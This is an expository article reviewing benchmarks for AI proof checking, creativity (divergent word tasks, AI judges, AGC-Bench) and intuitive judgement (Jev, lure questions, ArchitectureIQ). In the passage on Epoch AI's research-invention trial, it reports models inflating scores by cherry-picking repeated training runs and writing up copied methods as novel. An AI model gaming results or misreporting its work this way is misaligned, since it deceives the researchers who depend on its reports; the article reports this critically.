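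| Model | Checking (%) | Masks (%) | Gaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44 | 38 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 32 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 34 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 0 |

The individual steps in these long proofs are no harder. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried some of the masked proofs by hand and made steady progress. But one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so small error rates compound. If a model fills each mask correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a proof with 60 masks about 55% of the time. At 99.9% per mask, that rises to 94%. The long versions therefore mainly measure how reliably a model keeps track of hundreds of lines, and a low score on them is poor evidence that it can't draw the inferences.

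Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude from the reversed rankings that checking proofs is a separate ability from producing them. This would be an important finding, but it is based on only four models and 50 proofs per task, with margins of error of about 13 points on most scores. Claude also scored zero for gaps partly because it returned no usable answer to about half the problems. On the short proofs, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have similar scores, and among the six models in the first table, those that check proofs better mostly also write them better.

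### Finding a proof and checking one

By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity defined much like the determinant, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Both came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean confirmed the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one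 sphere*.

These proofs show that AI systems can produce long chains of valid inference. But proving a new theorem, like any hard task, doesn't test logic alone. Logic determines whether each step is allowed, but not which of the many allowed steps to take. Choosing them requires guessing which intermediate results will help, noticing a resemblance to a problem from another field, and sometimes inventing a new object.

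A Lean proof also doesn't show how reliable the model's own inferences are. If a model can submit drafts and correct them, it may make many invalid steps that the checker catches before the final proof. Lean can do some of the inference itself, too. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that a single command may stand for thousands of elementary steps.

Checking a given proof comes closer to testing logic alone than finding one does, because the solver doesn't have to search for the steps. The work of checking grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, whereas each additional letter in a problem doubles the number of cases a search may have to consider. Checking still requires reading and memory, so a designer should keep the proofs short, use meaningless letters, change one step in half of the proofs to make them faulty, and have the solver locate the error. Asking the same system to prove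 the same theorems would then show how much harder it is to find a proof than to check one.

Only 9 of the 50 long proofs in PROOFGRID's checking task contained an error, so a model that approved every proof would have scored 82% on the yes-or-no question of whether a proof was correct. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, which means it made about 26 mistakes, at least 17 of them rejections of correct proofs. Either a bias toward rejecting proofs or poor logic could produce that result. With equal numbers of correct and faulty proofs, the examiner could report separately how often a model misses errors and how often it reports errors that aren't there.

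### Matching patterns or reasoning

Critics often say that language models only match patterns and do not reason, and there has been good evidence for this about particular models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2025 analysis of Olympiad problems by Mahdavi and colleagues, in which only 12.5% of o1's correct final answers, and none of DeepSeek R1's, came with fully correct reasoning. They called the excitement about Olympiad results premature. The Lean-checked proofs of late 2026 show that newer systems can produce long arguments in which every step is valid.

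The claim that models match patterns instead of reasoning logically is hard to assess because applying a rule of logic is itself a kind of pattern matching. Anyone who concludes "B" from "if A then B" and "A" has recognised a form and filled in its slots. Critics usually mean that models respond to the wrong patterns, such as familiar wording or a believable conclusion, and behavioural tests can check this.

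A system that follows logical form should give the same verdict when the words change but the form does not, and a different one when a small edit, such as moving a "not", makes a valid argument invalid. It should also judge the same step in the same way wherever it occurs. But in PROOFGRID, GPT-5 correctly objected when one proof skipped a required step in removing a double negation, then accepted the same omission in another. Some models wrote a correct proof and later rejected it. These lapses suggest that the models did not apply a fixed rule, although inattention would produce similar errors.

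The students in Evans and colleagues' experiments were sensitive to content but clearly also used logic, so sensitivity to content alone doesn't show that a model lacks logic. Measuring the size of the effect for a given model and kind of problem is more useful. The best models in Poddar and colleagues' study show almost no effect on syllogisms, while some reasoning models lose 30 points or more on the selection task when the rule is arbitrary.

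A model could still judge syllogisms correctly from a memorised list, because there are only 256 types. Memorisation is a much less credible explanation for success on newly generated arguments with many letters, because there are too many of these for any list. If a model keeps judging them correctly, including pairs that differ by a single "not", it is working out what follows, even if it does so by matching patterns.

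## Testing creative generation

Researchers test creativity by judging whether each answer is both new and good of its kind. They cannot use an answer key, because an idea that the examiner has already written down is not very new. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes an experiment by Heinen and Johnson in which people responded to a noun with a verb. Random verbs scored highest for novelty and lowest for appropriateness, common verbs scored lowest for novelty and highest for appropriateness, and creative verbs scored in between on both. Given "candle", for example, "burn" would be common, "negotiate" would be random, and "weep" would be creative because it is unusual but fits the dripping wax.

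The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within existing rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as mathematicians did when they dropped one of Euclid's axioms and found other consistent geometries. Most tests for AI systems cover only the first two. Beaty and colleagues list transformational creativity as still hard to assess. One reason is that new rules may also change what counts as good.

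### Uses for a brick

In the Alternate Uses Task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford described in the 1960s, people think of as many uses as they can for a common object within a time limit. Raters then judge how original the uses are. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one.

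The task has problems even with people, because the ratings are subjective and a bricklayer has an advantage with bricks. A language model may also have read lists of good answers, including using a brick as a paperweight, because the test is so well known. Counting ideas is of some use for assessing a person working against the clock, but of little use for a program that can write two hundred in a minute.

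Researchers can replace the raters with a program that compares the meanings of answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) asks models for uses of a rope in one to five words and rewrites each answer as "A potential use of the rope is ...", so that differences in layout don't count as differences in ideas.

### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task, from 2021, needs no raters at all. People list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words that appear in similar contexts. The semantic distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 0 for identical words and about 1 for unrelated ones. The score is 100 times the mean distance over all the pairs:

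score = 100 × mean of (1 − cos(word i, word j))

Three words with pairwise distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 have a mean distance of 0.8 and score 80. The standard procedure uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. Zhuo and colleagues used all ten words (45 pairs) and found a mean score of 80.86 among 26,585 people, with a standard deviation of 6.58.

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on this test. But the score measures only novelty, so a list of random words can score highly. Nakajima and colleagues made 500 lists of ten nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. None of the model families they tested beat the random lists at any temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Most families also scored higher when the researchers named the test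 and told the models to maximise the score.

The task still has some use for testing people. Their scores correlate with their results on other creativity tests, probably because people find it hard to be random and have to search their memories for distant ideas. A computer can easily produce random answers, so the same score is weaker evidence of creativity in a computer.

Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, on how unrelated their chosen words were. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, and the researchers conclude that scaling alone may not keep improving divergent creativity. However, two words can hardly be more than unrelated, so scores on this test would level off even if creativity kept improving. The researchers found the same pattern when models wrote plot summaries, but the prompts gave the titles and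 years of real films, so a large model may have been reproducing a memorized plot.

Nakajima and colleagues fixed the word task by adding a cue, such as "unity". The ten words must still differ from one another, but each must also relate to the cue. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "unity" with "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven other words. Random lists now fail because they are unrelated to the cue. On this version, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and produced less varied words. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training makes models' answers more appropriate and less creative.

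The scoring may exaggerate this effect. Closeness to the cue works mainly as a minimum that a list has to reach before its novelty counts. Words that are all close to the same cue can't be very far from one another, so a model that follows the instruction more faithfully than the minimum requires will lose points.

### Comparisons with people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people on the ten-word task. Several leading models beat the human average, but the top half of the human responses averaged higher than any model.

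The researchers selected the top half of people by score and compared them with all of a model's responses, good and bad, so the result does not mean that half of all people beat the models. If scores follow a bell curve with the mean and spread that Zhuo and colleagues found, the top half of people averages about 86. GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at its highest temperature, which was better than 72% of people but still below the top half's average.

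Chen and Ding reported a figure of 96% for GPT-4 on nominally the same test. The two teams used different human samples and may have used different versions of the model. Beaty and colleagues cite *Rethinking creativity evaluation*, a 2026 critique by Lu and colleagues, which lists sensitivity to prompts, inconsistency and possible contamination as reasons why a score on a single creativity benchmark may not reflect creative ability. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' results show sensitivity to prompts, since GPT-4 scored higher when the prompt suggested choosing words with varied etymologies.

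Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed the literature in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* and found that models beat the average person on divergent-thinking tasks in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. They note that part of the advantage depends on how many ideas the models produce.

Beaty and colleagues gave people and models the same five tasks, which included thinking of uses for objects, creating metaphors and writing short stories. After removing invalid entries, they had results for 201 people and 80 models. In standardised units, the best person scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. This lead is small, and the larger group is likely to have the higher top score even if the two groups are equally good.

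Some of the answers are less impressive than you might expect from the ranking. For the brick, the top-ranked person proposed using it to show parents why their old phone would no longer activate, a joke on "bricked" phones. Kimi K2 also turned the brick into a phone, for holidays away from screens. The second-ranked person suggested bookends, tamping down soil and a base for candles. These uses are practical but hardly surprising, though they made up only part of that person's total.

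### Judges that are also language models

Stories and jokes need a judge, and in large studies the judge is usually another language model. Some judges are harsher than others. If one gives most stories a 4 and another gives the same stories a 3, a system scored by the first judge will look better than an equally good system scored by the second.

In AGC-Bench, their large creativity benchmark, Beaty and colleagues corrected for this. Two of three AI judges rated each of about 92,000 answers, and a statistical model then separated the quality of an answer from the habits of the judge:

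P(rating above k) = σ(α × (θ − β))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is the quality at which this judge has an even chance of rating an answer above k, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient judge, with typical thresholds about 0.9 standard deviations below average quality, while Gemini 3 Flash's were close to average. The correction hardly changed the order of the models (the rankings before and after correlate at 0.95).

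Correcting for severity does not remove a judge's taste for certain writers. Beaty and colleagues also used 718 short stories from an earlier study to compare human ratings with those of two AI judges, one of which, AGC-Judge, they had trained on their own corrected ratings. These are the average scores out of 5:

| Author of the stories | Human raters | GPT judge | AGC-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.93 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
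| GPT-3 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 2.98 |

Human raters scored people's stories and GPT-4's almost the same, but the GPT judge scored GPT-4's 0.83 points higher. The same judge scored GPT-3's stories slightly below people's, so a general preference for machine writing does not explain the gap. AGC-Judge has the same bias to a smaller degree.

On the five shared tasks, AGC-Judge gave models an average of 33.5 out of 50 and people 22.1. When the prompt warned it about a bias towards machines and disclosed who had written each answer, the gap fell from 11.4 points to 7.4. Neither gap shows who was more creative, because the judge may just have added points for people in response to the new prompt.

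Human raters are not a firm standard either. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accepted an AI judge if it agreed with a group of human raters about as well as the individual raters did. This is not a demanding test, because agreement among those raters ranged from 0.40 to 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters were also computer scientists, not writers or critics.

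### One creative ability or several

Psychologists have long argued over whether creativity is one ability or many. To test this in AI models, Beaty and colleagues screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks, and ran 83 models on 67 text datasets taken from them. They sorted the datasets into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language and humour. In one problem, the model must work out how to free a stuck desk drawer with items such as a coaster, a shoebox and an ice cube tray.

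A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in the six domain scores. If the domains were unrelated, the largest factor would account for little more than a sixth. This implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between domains, so a model that tells good stories will usually also do well at jokes and metaphors. One exception is Kimi K2.5, which came first in problem solving but was not among the top five in any other domain.

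Hou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested 17 models on eight tasks and divided the measures into quality, novelty and diversity. Novelty is how far a single answer departs from what already exists, while diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another. Measures from different domains agreed only weakly, and novelty measures often disagreed even with each other. Scores for surprising turns in short stories had a correlation of −0.25 with scores for unusual solutions to programming problems. Hou and colleagues conclude that success in one creative domain "rarely generalizes to others".

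Most of this disagreement comes from how the two studies combine their results. The correlations that Hou and colleagues discuss are between individual measures, which are noisy. They also publish each model's averages for divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning, which correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.68. With only 17 models the uncertainty is large, so a correlation of 0.65 could be anything from about 0.25 to 0.86, but the figures are compatible with Beaty and colleagues' 0.78. Both data sets suggest that models which are good at one broad kind of creative task tend to be good at the others, and that a single measure of novelty is a poor guide to how well they do.

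Hou and colleagues explain convincingly why novelty is hard to measure. Researchers can measure quality and diversity from a model's own answers, but measuring novelty always requires comparing those answers with something else. The comparison depends on the task, and might be with published text, known solutions to a maths problem or the usual uses of a bottle.

### Whether the single factor is creativity

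Even if creativity tests share a factor, that factor could be general competence. Beaty and colleagues' composite score correlated at 0.55 with letter-string analogies, their test of fluid reasoning, and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. They conclude that creativity is related to both but separable. The separation is less clear against broader measures. The composite correlated at 0.77 with a general index that combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and at 0.69 with the number of parameters among the 42 open-weight models for which this is known.

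Beaty and colleagues tested whether the factor was just fluid reasoning by removing the part of each domain score that letter-string accuracy could predict. The factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variation. But letter-string accuracy explains less than a third of the variation in the composite, so removing its effect would leave most of any general competence in place. A stricter test would remove the effects of reasoning, knowledge and model size together, then measure whether scores in the six domains still correlated.

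The scoring adds to the doubt. The full release has 78 datasets, some with images. Of these, 58 are scored by formulas, several of which count exact matches or overlap with a reference answer. Models score higher on those by giving the expected answer, which is close to the opposite of novelty. Formula-scored and judge-scored datasets each produce a single factor when analysed separately, so the result does not depend on AI judges, but general competence would produce the same result.

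One finding does favour a separate ability. Beaty and colleagues asked models to rate 1,862 creative responses that people had already rated, and models with higher composite scores agreed more closely with the human ratings. The relationship remained, at a modest 0.34, after the researchers controlled for the reasoning and knowledge tests. However, this finding concerns recognising creative work, and being good at that does not always mean being good at producing it.

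### Telling a model to be creative

Beaty and colleagues also tried selective manipulation. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised scores by 1.40 standardised units, while turning on reasoning in 10 models raised scores by 0.34. They take the difference as evidence that the benchmark measures creativity and not reasoning.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The two experiments used different sets of models, partly because some models had no reliable switch for reasoning. The standardised effect is also easy to misread, because it is the average change divided by the standard deviation of that change across models. An average gain of 2 points with a standard deviation of 1 gives an effect of 2.0, while an average gain of 10 points with a standard deviation of 20 gives only 0.5. The 1.40 therefore shows that the prompt had a consistent effect across models,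 but not that it had a larger effect than reasoning did.

The scoring matters even more. The researchers ran both experiments on the five shared tasks, where a program measured novelty and diversity and checked quality only by testing whether answers were valid. Telling a model to be creative therefore amounts to asking for exactly what the program measures. Telling it to be effective may push it towards safe answers, which would lower its scores and widen the gap. Similar instructions also raise people's originality scores, and nobody takes this as evidence that they have gained a new ability.

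Results on the five tasks also do not carry over easily to the whole benchmark. The two rankings of models correlate at 0.56. Ministral 8B rises from 69th on the full benchmark to 3rd on the five tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from 14th to 80th and last. If the full benchmark measures creativity, the five tasks measure something noticeably different, and the experiments with prompts provide little evidence about creativity.

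A better version would make both changes to the same models, have judges score quality, and add a reasoning test to check whether each change mainly affected the score it was meant to raise.

### The same idea from every model

In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists of unrelated words contained "ocean". GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, and "elephant" was also GPT-3.5's most common word. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

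A test that scores one list at a time misses this repetition, since "ocean" is just as far from "microscope" on the five-hundredth list as on the first. The same problem occurs with longer texts. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports that a single story from a model may seem creative even though the stories as a group are very similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models also give similar answers to the same open-ended questions.

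It is not clear that a model should be marked down for repeating itself when asked the same question 500 times. This is a bit like asking one person 500 times and wiping their memory after each answer, and that person might repeat themselves too. Answers from 500 different people will vary more. To judge what one system can do, it is fairer to compare it with a single person who gives several answers in a row.

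The repetition matters for novelty, however, because an idea that most models offer to most users is not new, even if it looks unusual. Examiners can collect many answers from several models, group those that express the same idea, and give credit only for rare ones. A random list would also score well, so they would still have to check that the rare ideas were good.

### Testing whether an invention works

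Some creative products can be tested by using them, so no one has to judge their quality. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a trial of this kind, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing SDPO.

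On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once the researchers accounted for that. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score best. In its working, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups presented the methods as new and barely mentioned the earlier work they were based on. A judge who scored only the write-ups for originality and detail could easily have given them good marks.

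The low scores partly reflect skills other than creativity, because the contestants also had to write code, run experiments and interpret the results. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they did not need to invent anything, but they still did not match it. Fable 5 did not match it either when the researchers gave it the text. Carrying out an idea was evidently a large part of the difficulty, so the first two models tested may have had better ideas than their results suggest.

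Systems have done much better in mathematics, where AI-written proofs of long-open conjectures are new and valuable by any ordinary standard. A system can use a proof checker to find out within moments whether a step works. In machine learning, each idea may take hours of computing to try and the result is noisy, so a system with equally good ideas would make slower progress. Outcome tests also cover only fields where somebody can measure success, which leaves out poetry, for example. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises the same limitation about most current tests of AI research.

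Epoch AI's trial tested only one problem and included no human participants. SDPO worked well enough for its inventors to publish it, and the trial does not show how many other ideas failed first. Most human researchers might also fall short of SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours. Giving a group of them the same task and budget would show whether 15% is a poor result or an ordinary one.

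## Testing intuitive judgement

Intuitive judgement is hard to test because an answer alone does not show whether the test-taker worked through any steps to reach it. Researchers have dealt with this problem so differently that tests of "intuition" measure abilities with little in common.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The best-known account of when human intuition is reliable is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein studied firefighters and other experts who decide well under pressure. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which some cues indicate what is happening or will happen, and enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Both conditions follow from Simon's view, which they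 accept, that intuition is recognition.

Nursing in neonatal intensive care meets these conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the conditions. In a study by Philip Tetlock, experts predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible.

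Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and confirmed it by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them. He would have received an excellent score on a test that counted correct predictions, so test-takers must have no influence on the outcomes they predict.

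Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and that expertise is usually patchy. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. A score for intuition therefore applies only to the field tested. The same is likely true of AI systems, since they too can learn only the cues in their training data.

### Answering without written steps

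Testers can rule out written reasoning steps by using a model that cannot write. TypeSafe AI sells one called Jev, which takes a description of a situation and a list of options and returns only a probability for each option. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2).

Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, describe an open-weight model that does the same job. One part of the network reads the situation and another reads the question and its options. A small final component then gives each option i a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

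p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all options j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%. A short request typically takes 36 milliseconds. In the last stage of training, Bongard learned from the outcomes of actions in simulated environments, which raised its accuracy on a fixed set of decisions from 50.6% to 64.8%. This training is much like the practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe.

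Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ruoss and colleagues in which networks trained on chess positions played at grandmaster level without search, that is, without trying out possible continuations. CHUMP, the older program that chose moves by recognising groups of pieces, played badly without search. The newer result makes it more plausible that recognition alone can produce excellent play. However, a large network carries out many layers of calculation before it answers, and researchers cannot tell from its moves whether those calculations amount to recognition or to a compressed kind of analysis.

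Yang, Tang and colleagues found a clear limit to what Jev can do in one step (*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, 2026). They tested it on small games in which its payoff also depends on an opponent's choice. In one game, action B gives Jev a payoff of 54, 2 or 83, depending on whether the opponent plays X, Y or Z, while action C gives it 86, 85 or 62. C has the higher average, but Z gives the opponent the highest payoff whatever Jev does. A rational opponent will therefore play Z, which makes B the best reply, but Jev gave C a probability of 79%.

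In games like this one, where the action with the best average is not the best reply, Jev was right 33% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers told it the opponent's move, it was right 98% of the time. When they asked it separately to predict that move, it was right in 90% of games. When a program passed Jev's own prediction back to it in a second request, it chose correctly 94% of the time. Jev could evidently predict the move and choose a reply to a known move, but it could not use its prediction to choose a reply within a single step. A chain of thought would help with this.

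### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people immediately think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of students at top universities such as MIT and Princeton get this wrong, as do up to 90% of students at less selective ones.

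This is the most famous item in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. All three of its questions are lure items, meaning the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, note that scores on Frederick's test predict performance on other reasoning tasks even after accounting for standard intelligence measures. They also report the criticism that his test largely measures numerical ability.

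The questions have also become too well known. Among 473 adults recruited online, between 40% and 74% had already seen each item of a later version, the CRT2. Weatherhead and colleagues wrote four new items, which only 5% to 32% had seen before. The two sets may measure much the same tendency. Their scores correlated at just 0.26, but their reliabilities were only 0.24 and 0.54, and Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.26 / √(0.24 × 0.54), or about 0.72. The corrected figure is very rough when the tests are this unreliable.

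Lure items measure how well a person resists a first answer, not how good their intuition is. The designer picks questions on which first answers are wrong, so the results cannot show how often a person's first answers are right. Someone with terrible hunches can get full marks by checking every one, and a nurse with excellent hunches about sick babies may get every item wrong. Syllogisms that measure belief bias work the same way, with a believable conclusion as the lure.

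A careful examiner adds control versions in which the obvious answer is correct. For example, if the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, the ball does cost ten cents. A test-taker who has only learned to avoid obvious answers will do well on the lure items, where those answers are wrong, but badly on the controls.

Yang and colleagues gave Jev 150 lure questions from a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues. The table shows its results beside those that the earlier study reported for people and older models:

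| Test-taker | Answer format | Right (%) | Fell for the lure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Four options | 99 | 1 |
| People (455) | Open | 38 | 55 |
| GPT-3 | Open | 5 | 80 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | Open | 59 | 15 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | Open | 96 | 0 |

Jev also got 96% of the matched controls right, so it does not simply avoid obvious answers. But the comparison with people is unfair, because they had to produce an answer and Jev only had to choose one. One of the options for the bat-and-ball question is five cents, which is easy to check because the bat then costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10. A fair comparison would give people the same four options. The questions have also been public since 2023, so Jev may have seen them in training.

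Jev's success shows that a system can resist a lure without writing any steps. When a person answers correctly, psychologists take it as a sign that they stopped to reflect. Examiners can't infer the same about a model, because its first attempt may have been right.

### Whether more reasoning reduces bias

If a chain of thought works like human deliberation, longer reasoning should reduce the biases that psychologists attribute to quick judgement. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) reported a test of this prediction with six biases, 30 scenarios and seven models. One bias was anchoring, the pull of a recently mentioned number on an estimate. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and then asking them to estimate the average cost. Their estimates should be about $35,000 higher than those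 of people first asked about $30,000.

Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as an anchor. The models answered on a scale with n points, and the bias score was

s = k × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moves from 4 to 6 in that direction, s is 0.2.

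Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. The average size of their bias was 0.03 higher (95% interval −0.01 to 0.07). Typical bias sizes were between 0.24 and 0.30, so a useful average reduction is unlikely. Bias also did not reliably fall as models reasoned for longer. The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reasoning ranged from none to an average of about 620 tokens at the highest limit.

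Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.16. Framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss, was reversed, with a score of −0.34. Loss aversion also tended to be reversed, but that need not be an error. Kraishan notes that a system that maximises expected value would answer the same way.

These results are limited to five scenarios per bias and to models well behind the best of late 2026. No model averaged more than about 3,400 reasoning tokens per call in any condition. Much longer reasoning in a stronger model might help.

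Reasoning seems to help when there is a right answer to work out, even a surprising one. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the measured effects of 40 policies. In one case, a daycare centre introduced fines for parents who arrived late, and lateness increased. On questions with three possible answers (an increase, a decrease or no significant change), asking models to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points when the finding was obvious and by 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive.

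He takes the smaller gain as a sign that reasoning only partly overcomes a wrong first impression. But only eight of these questions had counter-intuitive answers, and the three human annotators He used to check the classification agreed only moderately. Together with Kraishan's results, the gain suggests that writing out steps helps models work out causes and effects more than it helps them ignore an irrelevant detail.

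### What people see at a glance

In another group of tests, "intuition" means judgements that people make without effort. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about images and silent video clips. Test-takers might judge whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 44.6%.

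The human score partly reflects how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. They started with 3,466 and kept only those whose answers every reviewer accepted, so questions on which people disagree were unlikely to be included. The gap still shows that models miss many things that people agree on, though it is less clear that this is due to a lack of intuition.

The models averaged about 4,000 reasoning tokens per question, and the score depends only on the answer, regardless of how long it took. The test therefore measures whether a model can work out, with plenty of reasoning, what people find obvious. At least one question also tests pattern recognition in the sense used in earlier sections. The solver has to complete a number series in a photograph by inferring the hidden label on a beaker from the evenly spaced numbers on its neighbours.

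Many of the failures also seem to come from poor vision. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 wrong answers and attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as mistaking what an object was, which way it faced or how big it was. They attributed another 41% to inferring something the picture does not show, and 5% to reasoning. The 41% includes cases where the model missed a decisive visual cue, which made up 21% of all failures. If those also count as perceptual errors, perception accounts for about three quarters of the failures.

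Models scored much higher when they could examine the material more closely. Claude Opus 5's score on 388 of the questions rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked inside Claude Code, a program that let it use tools to inspect the images and clips. It also reasoned for much longer there, so the tools may not explain the whole gain. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points on the videos when the researchers gave it up to 500 frames per clip instead of 10.

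But perception and intuition are hard to separate if Simon is right that intuition is recognition. Recognising at once who is in charge of a meeting is a good example of intuition, yet a model that gets it wrong may be counted as making a perceptual error, because this classification treats misidentifying a person's role as one. Misjudging the width of a parking space is a better example of a purely visual failure. Examiners could give models an accurate written description of each scene, without the answer, and see how much of the gap remains.

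### Predicting which experiment will work

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what Kahneman and Klein mean by expert intuition. Each of its 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a neural network, and the test-taker predicts which recipe will work best. Ren and colleagues ran the recipes to find the right answers, and kept only questions on which the same recipe performed best across ten different random starts. The code determines the answer, but nobody can run it in their head, so the test-taker has to rely on judgement.

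The leading models got about 76% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions. They averaged 51%, and the best of them scored 66%. That score has a margin of error of about 13 points and, as the highest of ten, probably includes some luck.

Ren and colleagues also varied the number of recipes, k, and found that accuracy roughly followed

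accuracy = a + (1 − a) / k

where a is the share of questions on which the test-taker knows the answer and does not have to guess. A score of 76% with three recipes gives an a of about 64%. The same formula gives 49% for the best researcher and about 27% for the average one.

The models' lead does not show that they generally have better intuition than experts. Researchers develop their hunches from the kinds of network and data they work with, and artificial datasets may offer few familiar cues. The lead also varied with the type of question. When the recipes differed only in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, leading models scored 85–87%. When they differed only in the network's architecture, most leading models scored about 60% and GPT-6 Astra scored 38%, while the best researcher scored 65%.

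As reasoning effort rose from none to the maximum, accuracy on 50 questions varied no more than would be expected by chance, and the models rarely changed their answers. This is good evidence that they were not working out the answers step by step.

However, the models may have been using quite simple cues. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 74.2% using 87 features of the dataset and recipes. This was almost as high as the leading models, although it had first learned from similar questions with known answers. The models' answers also depended little on the data. Ren and colleagues paired questions that had the same recipes but different datasets, with a different recipe winning on each. The models' accuracy on these pairs was only 46–50%, while picking the same recipe both times would score at most 50%, because it can be right for only one of the two datasets.

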